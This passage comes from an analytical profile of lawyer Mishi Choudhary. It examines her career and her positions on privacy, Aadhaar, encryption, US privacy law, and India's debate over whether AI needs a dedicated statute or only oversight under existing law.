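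Choudhary describes her paid and public-interest work as serving similar ends. She told Open Magazine that she worked in the field "to help make the future a more just place", because software made in India could change the world. When she left for Virtru, she told the Software Freedom Law Center that she would use the knowledge and relationships she had built to bring people more privacy and security, and that she would keep working with the free software community. But she gave up at least one public-interest job, as the kernel's mediator, within weeks of the move.

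Her clients' interests and the public's have often coincided. MouthShut wanted to stay in business, and its victory over the takedown rules also protected its reviewers. The interests coincide less on how to punish companies. In the BW Legal World interview she said that her technology clients constantly complained about India's "heavy-handed, unpredictable, ever-changing regulations". She wanted businesses that break the rules to pay damages rather than face criminal punishment, and specialised courts to hear the cases. Criminal penalties can push a company into deleting lawful posts, as Indian website operators know well. But damages only deter a company if somebody sues, and a person whose data a company has misused may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Faster courts would reduce this problem but not remove it.

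GNI reserves twelve board seats for companies and six for civil society, because the two groups often want different things. Choudhary holds one of the six while apparently working for a technology company. The overlap is smaller than it would be for a lawyer at Meta or Google, because Virtru sells encryption and doesn't run a social network that governments might want to censor. But its customers include US federal agencies, and GNI exists partly to scrutinise government demands for data. The board list gives only one affiliation for each member, so it shows hers as SFLC.in and not Virtru.

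Published criticism of her career choices is scarce. The main example is Techrights' *Not All Legal Counsels Are Fat Cats* (2023), a post on a partisan free software blog. It objects that SFLC, a charity, paid her more than $200,000 a year, more than it paid Moglen. It also repeats doubts from unnamed people about whether she cared more about money or freedom, but rejects them, describing her as a good person and noting that most lawyers could be called overpaid. The comparison with Moglen is also misleading, because he had a second job as a professor at Columbia. In 2022 the largest New York firms paid more than $200,000 to lawyers straight out of law school, so SFLC's pay for its legal director was not unusual.

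The post's complaint about Virtru has more substance. Virtru sells proprietary software, which users may not freely study or change, and its format comes from the NSA. Its board includes Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security. Virtru is an odd employer for a lawyer who spent her career on free software and whose mentor defended the author of PGP against the US government. Techrights itself replies that Choudhary is not to blame for her employer's products unless she personally does something wrong. OpenTDF also partly answers the complaint, because outsiders can inspect its code for weaknesses no matter who invented the format, though they cannot do this with Virtru's proprietary products.

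## Views on privacy, encryption and the regulation of AI

Choudhary's views on privacy predate her job as general counsel of Virtru, which sells encryption and so benefits when she persuades people to want more privacy. In 2018, when she was SFLC's legal director, she and Eben Moglen wrote newspaper columns against state surveillance in India. In May 2021, still in that post, she told Business Standard that large technology companies should be regulated without sacrificing users' rights.

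At Virtru, Choudhary has emphasized products more. In the first part of *Privacy*, a two-part podcast interview with the security software company Forcepoint in March 2023, she said she had wanted to work somewhere that gave people privacy tools before politicians worked out what rights they need.

### Freedom of thought and linked data

Choudhary bases her case for privacy on freedom of thought, which she described as being left alone in one's own head to form opinions, including wrong ones. She asked listeners to imagine the last 500 years if every book had reported its readers to the king or the pope, including how long they spent reading it, to the second. She said that e-readers now send such reports to the bookseller and that a government can demand them.

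The hosts asked why anyone who had done nothing wrong should care about privacy. She replied that a new government can outlaw what was legal yesterday, and that a young person who searches online to understand their sexuality is safe in some countries and in danger in others. Students try out foolish ideas and should not have to answer for them 20 years later. Companies also combine records from many databases and draw inferences from them, so nobody can judge the risk of a disclosure by looking at it alone.

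Choudhary thinks people can keep using convenient technology but should demand that it respect their rights. That demand is hard to meet when the convenience depends on users' data. For example, a map can't show live traffic unless many drivers' phones send their locations.

Her criticism of Aadhaar, the Indian identity system that gives each person a number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans, also centers on the danger of combined records. She discussed it in *Digital India*, an episode of Michael Kwet's podcast Tech Empire, sometime between 2018 and 2022, when she was SFLC's legal director. She makes the argument in detail in her columns with Moglen.

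In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The majority reasoned that the system could not support mass surveillance because the authority running it records that a person has proved their identity, but not why. Moglen and Choudhary (2018) replied in *Surveillance after the Aadhaar judgment*, an Indian Express column, that other databases already record the reason. For example, if a clinic's treatment records and a phone company's location records both include a patient's Aadhaar number, an official who obtains the two files can link them to the same person. Justice Chandrachud, who dissented, had called Aadhaar a bridge between the government's separate stores of data.

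Their legal argument builds on a 2017 ruling that recognised a right to privacy and required any intrusion to be proportionate to its purpose. They wrote that a court cannot assess proportionality if it ignores the gravest harm. They asked for legal and technical limits that would stop a government from attributing every recorded act to a named person, but not for the system's abolition.

The column understates the majority's case. Aadhaar helps deliver food and pensions to people who may have no other papers, and the judges set limits, such as cutting how long the authority may keep authentication records from five years to six months. The column's comparison with China describes what a future Indian government could do with the system and does not show that any government was doing it. But identity systems outlast governments, a concern the Court had taken seriously in the Section 66A case.

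In *Aadhaar*, a column for The Quint on the same verdict, Choudhary and Moglen were less gloomy. They described the result as the "avoidance of complete defeat" for those who wanted Aadhaar everywhere. The Court had refused to let compulsory use spread much further without new legislation, and they pointed out that this left the question to Parliament. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteer it. The data protection law it passed in 2023 allows the government to exempt its own agencies.

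They had made a separate argument about crime in The Times of India on 31 May 2018. In the passage that SFLC (2018) quoted, they objected that the government was collecting information that could compromise every citizen's identity while taking "no responsibility for the management of risks downstream". This objection is stronger for fingerprints than for most data, because a person can't change a stolen fingerprint the way they can change a password.

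### Encryption and the police

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices unlock a message, so the company that carries it can't read it. Choudhary defended this kind of encryption in the second part of Forcepoint's *Privacy*, saying that WhatsApp had changed privacy for a very large part of the world when it adopted it in 2016. The podcast's listing, To The Point - Cybersecurity's *Keep People At The Center of it All with Mishi Choudhary* (2023), gives the release date as 14 March 2023.

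The case for giving police access to encrypted messages is serious. A judge can authorise officers to search a house or open a letter, but nobody can carry out the equivalent order on an encrypted message, however grave the crime or good the evidence. A private company has then decided a question that legislatures and courts would normally decide. Records of who contacted whom may show that two suspects spoke, but not what they planned. In October 2020 India joined the United States, Britain and three other countries in a statement on these difficulties, which urged companies to work with governments on "mutually agreeable solutions" (Grover, Rajwade and Katira, 2021).

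Choudhary accepted that police need data when somebody has committed a crime, but argued that they can get much of it without reading messages. She said WhatsApp had used metadata alone, such as who sent a message and when, to find in a month 300,000 accounts distributing images of child sexual abuse. Software can also recognise known images by their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. She objected mainly to collecting everybody's data in advance in case it proves useful, because that treats the whole population as suspects. She wanted privacy as the default, with a legal process for pursuing people who commit crimes.

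This does not fully answer the case for access. Its more careful supporters also want a legal process, but they object that the process ends with a message nobody can read. Hashes match only images investigators already know, and WhatsApp cannot check them against messages it cannot see. The figure of 300,000 is also weaker evidence than she suggested. WhatsApp has credited user reports and scans of unencrypted pictures, such as profile photos, as well as metadata, and a banned account does not mean its owner was convicted.

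Her objection is much stronger against the rule India adopted. Since 2021, large messaging services have had to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) explains that if the message began abroad, this means the first person to share it within India. The government presents the rule as narrow because it applies only to serious offences, needs an official order and does not require the company to reveal the contents of other messages. But nobody knows in advance which message the police will ask about, so a service would have to keep some trace of every message, which is the collection in advance that Choudhary objects to.

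The government also said that the rule would leave encryption intact. Access Now's *Indian Government defence of Information Technology Rules places privacy and digital security* (2021) called this technically inaccurate. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court, where its lawyer said the company would rather leave India than remove encryption, according to Open's *Privacy Matters*.

### A privacy law for the United States

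The United States has no general federal privacy law, though several states have passed their own. Choudhary told Forcepoint's hosts that she wanted a federal law, mainly because the present system puts the burden on users. Companies use long terms of service to disclose what they will do, and people click to agree. Choudhary, who said she was paid to write such terms, called this legally robust but not very good for society, since busy people do not read them.

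She also spoke as a company lawyer who needs rules to stay stable once legislators settle them. Her preference for general rules also made her wary of banning TikTok. She thought the fears about its data collection had some basis but called bans a "blunt instrument". A ban on one app still lets other companies collect data.

Choudhary believed that Republicans and Democrats could agree on data collection if Congress kept it separate from content moderation, where arguments about political bias hinder agreement. She had some evidence, since a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. But the full House never voted on it, and a successor stalled in 2024. Much of the disagreement was over whether federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue, and separating out content moderation would not resolve either question.

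She did not expect a law soon, and said that until then people could buy more products that respect privacy. The interest of her employer, Virtru, is most obvious in this advice. Her example was a period tracker that women engineers at Virtru built with the company's open source technology around the time the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Such a tool can protect the data its user enters, but not the records that advertisers, insurers and phone companies already hold, which only a law can reach.

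### Duties for companies that use AI

AI came up only in passing in the 2023 podcast. Choudhary said more that November, after a fake video put the face of the actor Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. In The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row*, she said that the law had not kept up with deepfakes and that India's police, judges and courts were not trained to handle them. The government has since built a detection tool called FakeCheck and shared it with some law enforcement agencies for testing, according to a document before the Delhi High Court. The tool helps with detection, but officers still have to know which offence to investigate.

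Her broadest statement on AI is a list of duties she gave to the newspaper BusinessLine. It survives in SFLC.in's summary, *India needs better regulatory oversight for AI, not a new law*, which is undated, but the serial number in the article's web address suggests late December 2024. She was then at Virtru, although SFLC.in introduced her as its own founder.

She said that even a "light-touch" approach should place obligations on companies. The summary names them without giving details, but similar laws elsewhere show what each could involve:

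- Safety: testing a system for dangerous failures before release and fixing those that appear later.
- Transparency to consumers: telling people when they are dealing with a machine or looking at generated content.
- Reporting: giving a regulator information about serious incidents or about how a system works.
- Privacy safeguards: applying data protection law to personal information that a model has absorbed in training.
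- Protection for performers and dead celebrities: getting consent from the performer, or from the heirs, before copying a voice or face.
- Election integrity: labelling or removing deceptive fakes of candidates.
- A bar on "algorithmic discrimination": checking that software does not treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex or religion, in fields the law lists, such as jobs or loans.

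The list closely resembles laws that American states had just enacted. In 2024 California passed laws on AI transparency, digital copies of living and dead performers, election deepfakes and the privacy of data inside AI systems, and Colorado passed one on algorithmic discrimination in listed fields. Choudhary may well have had these in mind, though the summary does not mention them. New York City had addressed hiring earlier, in a 2021 law on automated employment tools that the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country.

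The duty on elections is the hardest to reconcile with her earlier work. A platform that fears a penalty for leaving up a deceptive video may also delete satire, much as review sites deleted honest criticism under the 2011 takedown rules. It is unclear from the summary how she would prevent this.

### Existing law or an AI statute

The Indian government has chosen a lighter approach than Choudhary's. Its November 2025 guidelines set out seven principles and rely mostly on voluntary measures. They describe existing law as enough for most of the risks and do not call for a separate AI statute for now.

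Matthan (2024) had already made a good case for this approach in *We may not need a new law to shield us from AI*, published in the newspaper Mint. He drew on a lecture in which the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a "law of the horse", since ordinary rules on sales and injuries already cover people who buy horses or get kicked by them. Similarly, forgery is a crime whether the forger uses a pen or an AI model. A statute written around today's systems could also be out of date within a few years, while training regulators would be useful under any law.

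Pavan Duggal, a technology lawyer, is among the most persistent advocates of a dedicated AI statute. In May 2026 he called the Information Technology Act of 2000 "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and said the 2023 data protection law was also inadequate, Asianet Newsable reported. The Week (2026) reported the same demand from experts at a summit that June, but Duggal chaired the summit and his firm helped to organise it, so the report is poor evidence of a wider consensus. The argument for a statute is stronger than the evidence of consensus. Voluntary rules mostly influence companies that were already careful, and people rejected by a lender's software cannot complain about bias they cannot detect. A legal duty to test the software and disclose the results would produce evidence of any such bias.

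Existing law covers fraud and forgery well but discrimination badly, because the Constitution's guarantee of equality mainly binds the state and India has no general law against discrimination by private businesses. A biased hiring tool might therefore be legal. Protection for performers is also patchy, and *Combatting AI deepfakes to safeguard Indian cricketers’ image rights* (Sebastian and Vaidyanathan, 2026) finds weaknesses in it for women athletes. BusinessLine's headline put Choudhary among experts who wanted better oversight and no new law, but at least one of her proposals, a bar on discrimination, would probably need an Act of Parliament, even if it only amended an existing one.

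She also spoke of "obligations", whereas the government prefers voluntary commitments. In March 2024, the electronics ministry had already advised platforms to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to elections from their AI models, as AI Spectrum India reported. Two of those concerns are also on Choudhary's list. The ministry also told companies to get permission before releasing untested models, but dropped that demand within two weeks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that such advisories are not binding rules. A company that ignored the advice on discrimination would have been hard to penalise for that alone. Patel (2025) reported in *AI regulation in India needs teeth, enforcement of clear laws, experts say* that panellists discussing the November 2025 guidelines asked for concrete rules in critical sectors such as healthcare.

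The two camps also disagree about enforcement. The guidelines leave it to existing regulators, coordinated by a new group. This draws on the expertise of banking and medical regulators, for example, but can leave gaps between sectors. A statute could create one authority with power over all sectors. SFLC.in's summary does not record which approach Choudhary prefers. The lack of training among police and judges, which she criticized in 2023, is a problem for both, since cases under a new statute would end up in the same courts.

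In February 2026 the government did impose binding rules, though only for AI-generated content. Services that produce realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them and embed a lasting marker of their origin, and large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The Regulatory Review's *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required the label to take up a fixed share of the content, but the final rules dropped the fixed size. They also cut the deadline for obeying a takedown order from 36 hours to three, which leaves platforms little time to check whether an order is lawful or even genuine.

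These rules match the transparency part of Choudhary's list and give some help to performers and candidates whose likenesses might be faked. They do not require companies to test their models for safety or apply to banks that use AI to choose borrowers. She made her remarks more than a year before the rules appeared, and the overlap is not evidence that she influenced or supports them.

India apparently still had no general AI statute in September 2026, when the Hindustan Times opinion piece *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* (2026) called for regulation on the ground that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI. Choudhary's concerns are different. None of her interviews and columns described above deals with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or with the risk of an AI catastrophe. She comes closest in the 2023 podcast, where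 she says platform companies are "building a machine with the mind of a God", referring to how closely they watch people and how much they influence them.
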